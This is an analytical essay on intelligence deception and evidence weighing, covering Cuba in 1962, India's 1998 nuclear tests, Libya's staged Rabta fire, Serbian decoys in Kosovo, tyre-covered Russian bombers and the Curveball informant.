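The first of the two refugee sightings was on 12 September, and the U-2 flight that made the discovery took place 32 days later. The second report took 15 of those days to reach Washington, and analysts spent about six more comparing the evidence and preparing the target card. The committee took another six days to approve the flight, and five more passed before the plane could fly. The confirmation rule accounts for at most the last 11 days. Reports from Cuba could not have arrived much faster, because refugees had to escape first and the CIA's agents there mostly sent their reports in secret writing.

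The restrictions on flights probably caused more delay than the rule did. A routine U-2 flight over western Cuba could in principle have found missile equipment from about 17 September, without a refugee report. The inspector general did not know whether the weather would have allowed this, so the restrictions delayed the discovery by at most the four weeks between that date and the actual flight.

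A separate order makes the effect of the rule hard to measure. From about 6 September, Kennedy had also forbidden publication of anything about offensive weapons without his permission, except in the Checklist, a daily intelligence summary for him and a few advisers. But the Checklist's writers took most of their material on Cuba from a publication subject to the ban. They left out all eight of the reports that the inspector general considered most significant. Lehman concluded that, without the ban, Kennedy might at most have heard of suspicious activity at San Cristóbal slightly more than a week earlier. Lehman was not an impartial judge, however. In a covering note, he described this part of his review as an attempt to "write around the President's role".

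A subtler flaw in the rule was that it treated a photograph that showed nothing the same as no photograph, since analysts could publish in neither case. Suppose a refugee's report has a 10% chance of being right and, if it is right, a clear photograph taken after the missiles arrived has a 90% chance of showing them. If the photograph shows nothing, the chance that the report is right falls to about 1%. If NPIC has no photograph, or only one from before the sighting, the chance remains 10%. With ten such unchecked reports whose errors were unrelated, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was right. The real figure would be lower because refugees tended to make the same mistake, taking anti-aircraft missiles for larger ones. Even so, unchecked reports deserved more attention than refuted ones.

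The Americans had little time. On 27 October McCone told Kennedy's advisers that three of the four SS-4 sites at San Cristóbal and two at Sagua la Grande appeared fully operational. Later Soviet evidence suggests the danger was somewhat less immediate. Hansen, citing Gribkov, says that only about half of the 36 SS-4s were ready for fuelling, which took 18 hours, and that the crews had not programmed any of them for flight.

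## India in 1998 and Libya in 1990: activity staged for satellites

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices under its desert test site at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and American intelligence gave no warning. The Americans had known for years where to look, but Indian engineers had worked out how to hide their preparations from satellites, and the CIA had no spy who could report what the satellites missed. In Cuba, by contrast, refugees had told the CIA where to send a U-2, and the Soviets had barely hidden their missiles from the air.

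### Signs of a coming test

Engineers preparing an underground test dig a shaft, lower the device into it and run cables to recording instruments on the surface. They then fill the shaft with earth or sand, known as stemming, to keep radioactive gas from escaping. An imagery analyst therefore looks for cables, earth piled near the shaft, and unusual traffic. More vehicles and people normally appear at a site before a test, according to *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998).

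American analysts saw all of these signs at Pokhran in late 1995. Burr (2013) collected declassified messages in which arms control officials in Washington followed the cables almost daily, and one official described the picture as "clear as mud". On 13 December they noted that one thick cable had become two smaller ones joined together. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps because the satellite had photographed them from another angle. People and trucks crowded a second drilling site, and one of the trucks was probably a satellite television truck.

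The photographs showed that India was preparing for a test, but not whether it would go ahead. The prime minister, Narasimha Rao, had authorised the preparations without intending to carry out the test. In January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged a test unlikely because it would be typical of Rao to let his scientists prepare but withhold permission. The bureau was right, but it had relied on its knowledge of Rao and Indian politics.

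### The photograph that Wisner showed

In mid-December 1995 the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned him that a test would backfire. President Clinton telephoned Rao, and India did not test. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review of the 1998 failure, thought American pressure had probably averted a test, though this would be wrong if Rao never meant to go ahead.

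The photograph also showed India what American satellites could see. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) says that Indian officials had asked why the Americans expected a test, and that Wisner replied by producing the imagery, which showed vehicles and test equipment moving about. The American ambassador had shown India which activities it needed to hide, whereas the British in 1944 had relied on decrypted messages to learn which of their lies the Germans believed. A press leak on 15 December made it public that the Americans had noticed the activity.

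After 1995, a photograph of a quiet site was weaker evidence that India was not preparing a test. As an invented example, suppose analysts thought there was a 20% chance that India was preparing one, and that an idle site would always look idle. If India had a 20% chance of hiding its preparations, a quiet picture would lower the analysts' estimate to about 5%. If India had learned enough to raise that chance to 80%, the picture would lower the estimate only to about 17%. An analyst who still interpreted quiet pictures as he had before 1995 would have become too confident that no test was coming.

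India had already surprised the Americans with its first test in 1974, so the protest was not the only reason it could do so. A State Department report from early 1972, included in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, warned that India might well succeed in hiding its preparations because the United States was giving them little attention.

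Jeremiah accepted that the disclosure had probably done some harm but defended it. He said intelligence has value when governments use it to achieve something. A government that discloses one set of signs then has to find others, and it need not show everything it has. Wisner could have protested without the photograph, but that would have made it easier for the Indians to deny everything.

### How India hid the 1998 tests

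The coalition government that carried out India's 1998 nuclear tests took office that March under Atal Behari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist BJP. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Shakti*, an independent history that draws on a book by the Indian writer Raj Chengappa, Vajpayee told his chief scientists on 9 April to set a date for the tests. An army convoy and transport aircraft began moving the devices from Mumbai before dawn on 1 May.

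Most of the concealment was aimed at overhead imagery. The army engineers did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same place by dawn, so that analysts would think it had not moved. They covered the cables, replanted native vegetation over them, and shaped piles of sand like the surrounding dunes. These measures addressed the features that had puzzled analysts in 1995. Clark and the Nuclear Weapon Archive both describe the night work, the equipment and the buried cables. Clark takes the details from the *New York Times*, and most of them probably originated with Indians involved in the project. The match with 1995 suggests the engineers had learned from the protest, though a competent engineer would have wanted to hide cables anyway.

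They also hung camouflage netting over the shafts, as a photograph of one shaft mouth shows. But the Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that if that shaft was dug in the early 1980s, it had presumably been uncovered for almost two decades, and a new net could have given it away. An analyst comparing old and new pictures might have noticed the change, as American analysts did when they compared ten years of pictures of the Soviet command posts near Moscow.

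Accounts of how India timed the work are less certain. Diamond, in *India able to evade satellites*, an Associated Press report, quotes an Indian physicist who said the engineers moved people and materials when the satellites were looking elsewhere, but he worked for an independent institute, not the project. Diamond also reports that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress that India had deliberately chosen a season of sandstorms. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the date to scheduling. The scientists needed 30 days, India's president was abroad until 10 May and did not know about the tests, and a chief scientist's daughter was getting married on 27 April, so they chose 11 May as the earliest practical day. The sandstorms may therefore have been a lucky coincidence.

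India used code names to protect its communications, calling the shaft for the largest device "White House" or "Whisky". Clark, citing an Indian article from 2018, says the names disguised the preparations from eavesdroppers. The names are well documented, but there is less evidence of how much they hid. One American official told Gertz that the satellites "saw and heard nothing", but they could also have heard nothing because nobody was transmitting anything useful.

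The main defence against human sources was to tell very few people. Neither the defence minister, George Fernandes, nor the president was told. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, pretending to attend conferences, and wore army fatigues at the site so that they would look like maintenance troops in pictures. Clark describes the travel arrangements in detail but gives no source. The claim that few people knew is better documented, since Jeremiah and the Congressional Research Service both reported it.

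Indian officials also gave diplomatic assurances that India had no immediate plans to test. A State Department spokesman counted 20 recent high-level contacts in which they had told the Americans this. Jeremiah said there was some evidence that not all of India's leaders knew about the tests, so some of these officials may have believed the assurances they gave.

The most elaborate claim is that India staged a decoy at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. Clark, relying on an *Indian Express* report published four days after the tests, says the Indians prepared to launch a small anti-aircraft missile there but brought in extra equipment to make it look like a test of the Agni, a much larger ballistic missile. The satellites then reportedly watched Chandipur, leaving little or no coverage of Pokhran. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about this,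 he said he would not give it much credence.

The evidence favours Jeremiah's account. Best (1998) says in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, the Congressional Research Service's review, that the agencies checked Pokhran regularly, though not constantly. A satellite also photographed activity there three days before the tests. The Indians may have staged something at Chandipur, but the agencies still watched Pokhran.

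Jeremiah said the Indians had run an effective denial activity. The term "denial" fits the nets, the buried cables, the code names and the small circle. The returned bulldozers, the false dunes, the fatigues and the assurances were deception, because they made the range look idle. A service can make up for denial by looking harder, but if a bulldozer is back in its usual place every morning, more daytime photographs only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

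### What the other streams had

The CIA had almost no human reporting on the tests. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), a news agency's summary of American press reports, says that the CIA had failed to recruit any spy with information on India's nuclear intentions. India had recently expelled the CIA's deputy station chief in New Delhi after he tried to recruit the head of Indian counterintelligence. Jeremiah avoided discussing India specifically but called American human intelligence seriously limited.

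The satellites had collected useful evidence, but analysts did not examine it in time. On 8 May one satellite photographed bulldozers near the site. Jeremiah said the agencies collected far more than their people could study, and Best quotes his remark that much of it ended up "on the cutting room floor". Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the site. Officials told Diamond that because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert on the night of Sunday 10 May.

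Then an analyst noticed that the Indians were taking down fences. Rediff says this happened shortly after 3 a.m. Washington time on 11 May, and that experienced officers took nearly five more hours to arrive and review the picture. By then the devices had exploded, at 6:13 a.m. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says the analyst saw suspicious activity six hours before the tests, which would be about midnight. On either account, the analyst saw the activity before the tests only because the wind had delayed them. The scientists had planned to fire at 9 a.m. in India, which was 11:30 p.m. on Sunday in Washington.

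The Americans also discounted public statements. The BJP had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and on 2 April Pakistan's prime minister wrote to Clinton that India was pressing ahead. But a CIA paper of 13 April suggested that no change in India's nuclear policy was imminent (Richelson 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*).

There were reasons for this judgement. Best notes that all the major Indian parties wanted to keep the nuclear option open, and that Vajpayee passed for a moderate. Jeremiah remarked that Pakistan had been giving such warnings since about 1974. India had also pulled back from testing more than once. Burr says specialists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory tended to rate India's technical ability low. Jeremiah blamed a shared assumption that Indian politicians would behave like Western ones, who often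 drop campaign promises once in office, and that no government would give up the economic benefits of good relations with the United States. American analysts judged what another government would do by what seemed sensible to them, as they had in the September 1962 estimate on Cuba.

In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), Tenet accepted all of Jeremiah's recommendations. Jeremiah wanted more people to read what the satellites collected, outside experts to challenge official assumptions, and closer coordination so that a lead from one channel could guide another. Richelson notes that the review of the 1974 failure was strikingly similar, and that its main findings included low priority and poor communication.

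### Would a second stream have given warning?

A spy close to Vajpayee could have given about a month's warning, since preparations for the May date began around 10 April. But the spy would have had to be one of a handful of people, and according to a former CIA officer in Rediff's summary, nobody had ever penetrated India's nuclear programme. A defence official one level further out might honestly have reported that no test was planned. This second intelligence stream would have agreed with the photographs, which showed nothing unusual, and made the Americans more confident of the wrong answer.

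A source with less access might have been enough. The devices travelled by truck through Mumbai, by air to Jaisalmer and by road to Pokhran, and delivering everything took three trips. Someone who reported unusual army convoys would not have known what they carried, any more than the Cuban refugees did. But the report could have given an analyst a reason to re-examine the satellite pictures, which from 8 May would have shown bulldozers.

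India did not control the satellites, and by 8 May they had collected evidence of renewed work, so the first two conditions for exposing a deception were largely met. But no analyst compared that evidence with the manifesto in time. Jeremiah's team later put ten analysts on the problem for about five days, and they could begin to piece together signs that something was happening. However, they already knew that India had tested. An analyst working before the tests had to decide whether the latest activity at Pokhran was unusual, when there had been activity there for years.

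A second stream of intelligence would probably have helped, mainly by indicating where and when to direct the first. It might not have prevented the tests. Jeremiah personally believed that the United States could not have talked India out of them.

### The fire at Rabta

Libya faced the opposite problem. It said its plant at Rabta, 50 miles south-west of Tripoli, made medicines, but American intelligence believed it made mustard gas. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* describes strong American hints that the plant might be bombed. The plant was too well known to hide, but Libya could try to make it look not worth bombing.

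On 14 March 1990 Libya announced that a fire had destroyed the plant, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. Early American intelligence reports and some of the press accepted that there had been a fire. *Poison Gas Laws*, a 1990 opinion article in The New York Times, began from the premise that the plant had burned down.

The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported on 30 March that a Libyan opposition group in exile had called the fire a hoax meant to head off an American strike, justify a crackdown at home and let production continue in secret. The newspaper added that commercial satellite pictures taken within days of the fire showed most of the buildings still standing and few signs of serious damage.

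In Bruce's account of the CIA's side, an analyst who had recently taken the agency's course on deception found that the Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke, and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. The agency then had to correct its published reporting, which was controversial inside the CIA because it revealed that some analysts had been fooled.

### How the rival explanations were compared

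Bruce says the analyst used analysis of competing hypotheses, a method then new to this kind of work. It turns Heuer's advice about listing several explanations into a table. The analyst writes the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then judges how likely each item would be under each explanation. He tries to eliminate explanations, and keeps the one with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most in its favour.

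The table below applies the method to Rabta. It is an illustration, not the CIA's own analysis.

| Evidence | Fire destroyed the plant | Small real fire, damage exaggerated | Staged fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke over the site | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Ambulances | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Dark marks on the walls | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Libya announces heavy damage | Expected | Expected | Expected |
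| Buildings mostly intact days later | Very unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Marks turn out to be paint | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
| Burned tyres account for the smoke | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |

The first four items fit all three explanations about equally well, so they hardly help to choose between them. Someone who considered only the first explanation would see that they fit it and might stop there. They are also the items the Libyans could most easily arrange. The intact buildings rule out the first explanation, but they don't prove a hoax, because a small fire and a boastful or confused announcement would look the same. Only the paint and the tyres point clearly to staging.

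The analyst should then ask how the conclusions would change if an important piece of evidence were wrong. If the "paint" were soot and the tyres had been in a scrapyard that caught fire, a small accidental fire would again be plausible, but the finding that the plant had survived would still hold. For an American government deciding whether the plant was still a threat, that finding mattered more than who had lit the fire.

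Bruce describes Rabta as a case that drew on several kinds of intelligence. In the public record, the most useful source besides imagery was the exile group's statement. The group had an obvious motive to embarrass Muammar Gaddafi and might have called any fire a hoax. But photographs could have refuted its claim by showing collapsed roofs, as they had refuted the false refugee reports from Cuba. The photographs did not depend on the exiles' honesty, so the agreement between the two was some evidence that the claim was true.

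The method does not check whether the evidence is independent. Three rows of the table could come from one set of photographs, and all three would be wrong if an interpreter misread them. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right explanation. Bruce's analyst had just taken a course on deception, which made it easier to include a staged fire as a possible explanation.

What happened at Rabta afterwards is disputed. Bruce says the plant was undamaged and went on producing chemical weapons. Lewis (2007), an arms control specialist, writes that Libya closed it in 1990 under diplomatic pressure and may have used the fire as an excuse. The photographs could show that the buildings were standing but were much weaker evidence of what was going on inside.

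The same method would have been harder to use on Pokhran. An analyst in April 1998 could have listed "India will test soon" and "India will keep its options open" as hypotheses, but Indian assurances and a quiet site would have been expected under both. Jeremiah said some CIA analysts would insist they had considered the alternatives and reached the same answer as in the previous decade. The Libyans had to keep the Rabta factory looking burned for as long as anyone kept photographing it, while the Indians had to keep Pokhran looking quiet only until they tested on 11 May.

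## Decoy vehicles in Kosovo and Ukraine

In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces from driving the Albanian population out of Kosovo. Yugoslav soldiers there set out dummy tanks and guns that had to fool a pilot only until he released his bombs, whereas the staged fire at Rabta had to fool analysts who could study photographs of the factory for days. After 78 days of bombing, President Slobodan Milosevic agreed to withdraw his forces, and NATO could inspect what its pilots had hit. The pilots had claimed 181 hits on tanks, but searchers on the ground found 26 wrecks.

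### What a decoy has to copy

A sensor records only some features of an object. A camera records shape, colour and shadow. An infrared sensor records heat, so a tank with a warm engine stands out against cool ground. Radar measures radio echoes, which depend mostly on an object's size, shape and material, and some radars also detect movement. A person looking at the result can also consider the surroundings, such as whether tracks lead to the tank.

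The cheapest decoys copy only the shape. The Independent reported in May 2000 that the Serbs built fake tanks from black logs on old lorry wheels, which looked just like real ones from the air. They also put up a false bridge of polyethylene sheeting 300 metres from a real one, and NATO "destroyed" it many times. Logs give off no engine heat, so a builder who expects infrared sensors must add a heat source. To fool radar, he needs metal surfaces of about the right size. To imitate movement, he needs a chassis and an engine, and to leave tracks, he has to bring a heavy vehicle to the site. The features must also be consistent with each other. For example, a tank that hasn't moved for a week should not have a hot engine.

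Suppose a decoy fools a camera 80% of the time, an infrared sensor 50% and a radar 40%, and that the three err independently. It would fool all of them only 16% of the time. But requiring all three sensors to agree also makes the attacker miss more real tanks. If each sensor recognises a real tank 90% of the time, all three recognise it only 73% of the time, so the attacker would miss more than a quarter of the real tanks, as well as any hidden in barns.

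Some Yugoslav units did try to create false heat signatures. Fisk (1999), in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, quotes an unnamed Yugoslav official who said that reservists burned tyres beside bridges to mislead heat-guided missiles and painted the roadways in several colours, which he said gave off different amounts of heat. The paint was still on many bridges when Fisk toured Kosovo, but that shows only that the army thought the trick worth trying. The same official said that missile crews fired and then replaced the real batteries with mock-ups. He reckoned that NATO needed at least 12 hours to find the launch point and bomb it, so the crews moved every 12 hours.

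Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes a similar time limit for the attacker. He flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo and found that intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike. He also describes how checking a radar report by eye prevented an attack on refugees. On the morning of 8 April, a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles west of Pristina. Haun flew over and saw that they were carrying refugees. The radar had correctly detected a moving convoy but could not show who was in it. Controllers then told him that a Predator, a drone with a video camera, had spotted two armoured personnel carriers and a tank. Haun found the vehicles by eye and destroyed the largest, which appeared to be a self-propelled gun in his missile's infrared picture.

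Pilots mostly stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and Haun says a decoy was difficult to tell from a real vehicle at that height. They usually bombed anything that looked like a real vehicle and assumed that a target that vanished had been a decoy. This made sense while bombs were plentiful and targets scarce, but a pilot who couldn't see the result might report a decoy as a tank.

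### How NATO arrived at its figures

| Tanks | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|
| 181 | Hits that NATO pilots reported |
| 120 | Pentagon briefing, 10 June 1999 |
| 110 | NATO's claim at the end of the campaign |
| 93 | NATO's review, 16 September 1999 |
| 26 | Wrecks that investigators found in July 1999 |
| 14 | Newsweek, May 2000, leaving out self-propelled guns |
| 13 | The Yugoslav army commander in Kosovo, June 1999 |

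The NATO and Pentagon figures include self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks from the air. The June figures seem to have been pilots' claims, roughly sifted. John Barry, one of the Newsweek reporters, wrote in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that the US Air Force's European headquarters had considered 124 of the 181 claims plausible, while NATO's analysis centre put the number at 110. In *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army, Nardulli, Perry and colleagues (2002) note that the Pentagon's slide did not specify whether the vehicles were destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. The defence secretary, William Cohen, however, told reporters that NATO had destroyed them.

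Six days later the Yugoslav commander, General Nebojsa Pavkovic, said he had lost 13 tanks, although Fisk gives his figure as seven. To find out who was right, General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, sent about 30 specialists to Kosovo, and in July they visited 429 places where pilots had reported strikes. The 26 vehicles they found wrecked beyond repair were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Their deputy leader later said in Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) that the team's job was to study what equipment remained, not to count successful strikes.

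A separate staff of about 200, under Brigadier General John Corley, then spent nine weeks comparing 1,955 pilot reports with other evidence. They accepted a report if at least one other source supported it. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives their results for the 181 tank claims:

- 26 matched the wrecks on the ground.
- 67 had support from other sources.
- 19 were duplicate reports of the same hit.
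- 60 were impossible to confirm.
- 9 were strikes on decoys.

So decoys explain little of the recorded difference between 181 and 93. Yet Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* quotes a former alliance commander as saying that NATO had hit "a lot of dummy and deception targets". Both could be right, because some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes probably hit decoys too, and a few burnt logs would have been easy to miss weeks later. Between 9 and 69 of the 181 strikes could have hit decoys, or more if the staff accepted some strikes on decoys as hits on tanks.

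### What the second source confirmed

Of the strikes that Corley's staff accepted, 55% had one source besides the pilot, and the rest had two or more. Barry wrote that in just over four in ten of the single-source cases, that source was a flash recorded by an infrared satellite. The flash could confirm that a bomb had exploded where the pilot said, but not that it had hit a real tank, because a bomb that hit a log tank or an empty field would have produced the same flash. If Barry's figures are right, the pilot's word was the only evidence of what he had hit in nearly a quarter of the accepted strikes.

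Stephen Aubin, who defended the review in the magazine, replied that Corley called the single-source cases "definitive" because the second source was strong enough to remove all doubt. Cockpit video of a burning tank might be that strong, but a flash isn't, and Aubin's reply did not mention the flashes. Corley had also told reporters that he had three or more sources more than 85% of the time. He later explained to Aubin that this figure applied only to the better-supported 45%.

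Aubin's account of how the staff reached 93 tanks is more convincing than Barry's. Barry said that the staff could make a case for only 77 and reached 93 by counting 16 multiple hits as separate kills. Aubin said that the 77 were in addition to the 26 wrecks, and that subtracting ten duplicates from the total gives 93. His sum fits the September 1999 breakdown of 26 wrecks and 67 others.

Barry wrote that only 40 of the 956 weapons NATO used against tanks were precision weapons, but Aubin wrote that the Air Force credited precision weapons with 81.7% of the tank kills, which would be 76 of the 93. Forty weapons could hardly have destroyed 76 tanks, so the two men were using different records or one of them was wrong.

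The main defence of the higher figure is that the Serbs took their damaged tanks away. Rebecca Grant, who had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, argues in *True Blue* (Air Force Magazine, 2000) that armies routinely clear damaged equipment from a battlefield, and that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks. Corley showed reporters video of transport vehicles carrying equipment under tarpaulins. By July, some of the strike sites were three months old. Haun also supports the argument, noting that of the vehicles he attacked, only those from the last days of the war were left behind.

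But the ground team found no drag marks. Nardulli and colleagues think that the Yugoslav army could have removed only a few wrecks, because it had few heavy transporters and was under constant threat from the air. They also see no reason why soldiers would risk their lives to recover tanks beyond repair. Near Mount Pastrik, where B-52 bombers had attacked late in the campaign, a pilot described the destruction of "quite a few vehicles". The team searched the area thoroughly and found neither wrecks nor fragments.

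NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal, according to Fisk. If the Yugoslav army had 350 tanks in Kosovo, as Clark estimated, it lost at most 100. But in June the Pentagon had said that 122 tanks were 41% of the total (Air Force Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*), which implies a total of about 300 and at most 50 losses. The total is too uncertain to establish how many tanks were lost, particularly as Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo more than tripled during the fighting.

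The other check comes from an arms control agreement under which Yugoslavia declared its equipment each year. It declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. The drop of nine is consistent with light losses, but NATO's team had seen 14 wrecked tanks. Yugoslavia may have replaced some of them or made a false declaration. Time reported that some of the bombed equipment was obsolete, so a few of the wrecks may never have been declared.

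Nardulli and colleagues conclude that the damage was relatively modest, and the evidence favours that conclusion. The 26 wrecks are the minimum number of vehicles destroyed, and the true number was probably not much higher. The figure of 93 is more defensible as a count of vehicles NATO hit, including some the Serbs could repair, but the satellite flashes weaken even that interpretation.

### Whether more sources helped

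As the campaign went on, NATO added Predators, the US Army's Hunter drones, artillery-locating radar and reports from people on the ground. Nardulli and colleagues say these additions made air attacks somewhat more effective. They don't quantify the improvement, which would be hard to do. Grant's daily figures show 11 accepted tank strikes by 30 April and the other 82 after that, but by late May the weather was clearer and NATO had many more aircraft.

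In 2010 Haun went back to six of the places he had bombed and asked local people what had been there. Their accounts matched his mission reports except at the one place where he had inferred the target rather than seen it himself. He was checking his own record, and he chose sites near main roads, away from the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys, so the result is weak evidence about NATO pilots in general.

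On 11 May 1999 a Predator drone watched Serbs move 20 military vehicles into a large building. The next day Haun looked for similar buildings around villages where intelligence had reported tanks. Near Viti he found a long metal barn, with muddy tracks leading to it from freshly dug earthworks like those the Serbs used to protect tanks. He bombed it and called in two Turkish F-16s, and it burned with pale yellowish-green smoke. His colleagues had reported the same smoke from the building the Predator had watched.

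For more than a decade he thought the strike had succeeded. In 2010 the owners told him that Serbian troops had kept tanks in the barn but had left the day before. When the bombs fell, the barn contained a tractor, a car and 60 sheep, and the owner and his wife had to run from the attached house. The tracks, the earthworks and the intelligence were all genuine, but none could show that the tanks had gone. The smoke couldn't show whether the barn had held tanks either, since it rose both from there and from a building that probably held armour.

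### Tyres on Russian bombers

In the war in Ukraine, the Russian air force has tried something close to the reverse of a decoy, making real aircraft look less like aircraft. A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. Tyres appeared on a smaller Su-34 that September. More than a year later, DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

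Some guided missiles carry a stored picture of the target and, near the end of their flight, steer towards whatever in the camera's view matches it best. Tyres on a wing break up its long straight edges and cover it in dark circles, which should make the match worse. A program trained on photographs of aircraft could have a similar problem if none of the aircraft had tyres on them.

In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on aircraft gave many computer vision models "difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as confirmation of the explanation it had thought most likely a year earlier, that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that find targets by image matching. Moore's job gives her remark some weight, but it is an American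 interpretation of Russian intentions. Business Insider notes that other observers thought the tyres might be shields. Oleniak argues in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* that the tyres disguise the aircraft's heat pattern from the Storm Shadow cruise missile's thermal camera, which would still be a defence against image matching, but with infrared images.

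When the first pictures came out, The War Zone wrote that the tyres' effectiveness was unknown and would depend on the weapon. The Russians were still using tyres 14 months later, which suggests that they saw some benefit, though tyres cost so little that they may have kept using them without much evidence.

The tyres didn't stop journalists from recognising the bombers in satellite pictures, even before they could work out what was lying on the wings, and the odd covering made them look harder. A program and a person can therefore make different mistakes with the same picture, and comparing their answers can reveal an error even when there is only one sensor. However, the journalists had plenty of time and knew that Engels-2 was a bomber base, which are advantages a missile lacks.

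Outsiders can also use satellite images to check damage claims much sooner than they could in 1999. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's bomber bases in June 2025, Ukraine said it had attacked Tu-160 bombers as well as older Tu-95s. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, neither satellite images nor video provided evidence of a destroyed Tu-160.

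### Generated pictures

A deceiver who can get a false picture to the target does not need to build a decoy. In *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, Meier (2025) explains how recent image programs work. Developers add random noise to a photograph in steps and train the program to remove it. The trained program can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture, guided by a written description.

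According to Meier, a deceiver can describe the scene he wants, without finding a location, a photographer or good light. He doesn't have to reuse an old photograph, which an investigator might trace, and he can produce very many pictures. Meier lists military deception among the activities that this will greatly affect.

A log tank needs a heater to pass an infrared check, but a forger who only has to deliver image files could try to generate an infrared picture to go with the ordinary one. The two pictures would still have to show the same shadows and the same number of vehicles. If the intelligence service he wants to deceive photographs the place with its own aircraft or satellite, he would need either a physical decoy or a way into the service's computers. A service that relies on pictures from social media has no such protection.

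An outsider can check such a picture against satellite imagery, as The War Zone did with a photograph of a tyre-covered Su-34. The undated photograph first appeared on a Russian Telegram channel, which later removed it. *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* reports that the site obtained a commercial satellite picture from 6 September 2023 showing an Su-34 in the same parking place at an air base near Voronezh. The match is good evidence of the location, because a forger would have needed to know where a real Su-34 had stood. A forger who did know could still have added the tyres to a genuine photograph.

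A picture that many people have passed on is harder to judge. Meier calls this information laundering and illustrates it with a Soviet operation. In 1983 an Indian newspaper published a planted story that the US Army had created AIDS in a laboratory. Newspapers in Africa and South America picked it up, two East German biologists claimed in 1986 to have proved it, and the American television network CBS referred to it in 1987. Someone who counted the newspapers, the scientists and the broadcast as separate sources would have counted the same Soviet story several times.

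## Curveball, 2000–2003: one informant counted as several sources

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies told the government that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. They attributed this to several sources, but nearly all the information came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it.

The fullest accounts of how this happened are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Silberman–Robb commission's report (2005). President Bush appointed the commission to find out why the agencies were wrong.

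### An informant the Americans could not question

After UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the American agencies had little reliable information about its laboratories. They also remembered underestimating Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when they thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In declarations that began in 1995, Iraq admitted to making 30,165 litres.

In early 2000, U.S. intelligence agencies began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer who had gone abroad. The commission does not name the country that was questioning him, but the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identified his handlers as Germany's intelligence service. He said that Iraq had built seven plants on trucks and railway wagons to evade inspectors, and that one had begun production as early as 1997. He also claimed to have been present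 in 1998 when a production accident killed 12 workers.

The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball, and said he would refuse to speak to Americans. They passed their own notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Curveball spoke a mixture of English and Arabic, interpreters translated his words into another European language, and DIA officers translated the result into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this had caused some misunderstandings. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him. The committee received 112.

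The DIA's human-source branch saw itself as a conduit and left it to analysts to decide whether Curveball was credible. The analysts could check whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, and they thought it was. But a chemical engineer could describe a plant plausibly without having seen one. Someone also had to check that he had worked where he claimed, and the DIA's branch did not try to do so.

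### From one source to "multiple" sources

In December 2000 the agencies accurately reported that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement by all the agencies, stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and cited multiple sources for the mobile plants.

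Between the first statement and the last, Curveball sent many more reports and three other people supplied one each, so his reports dominated the file. A biological weapons analyst at the State Department told the Senate committee that, without Curveball, analysts could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components that would support one.

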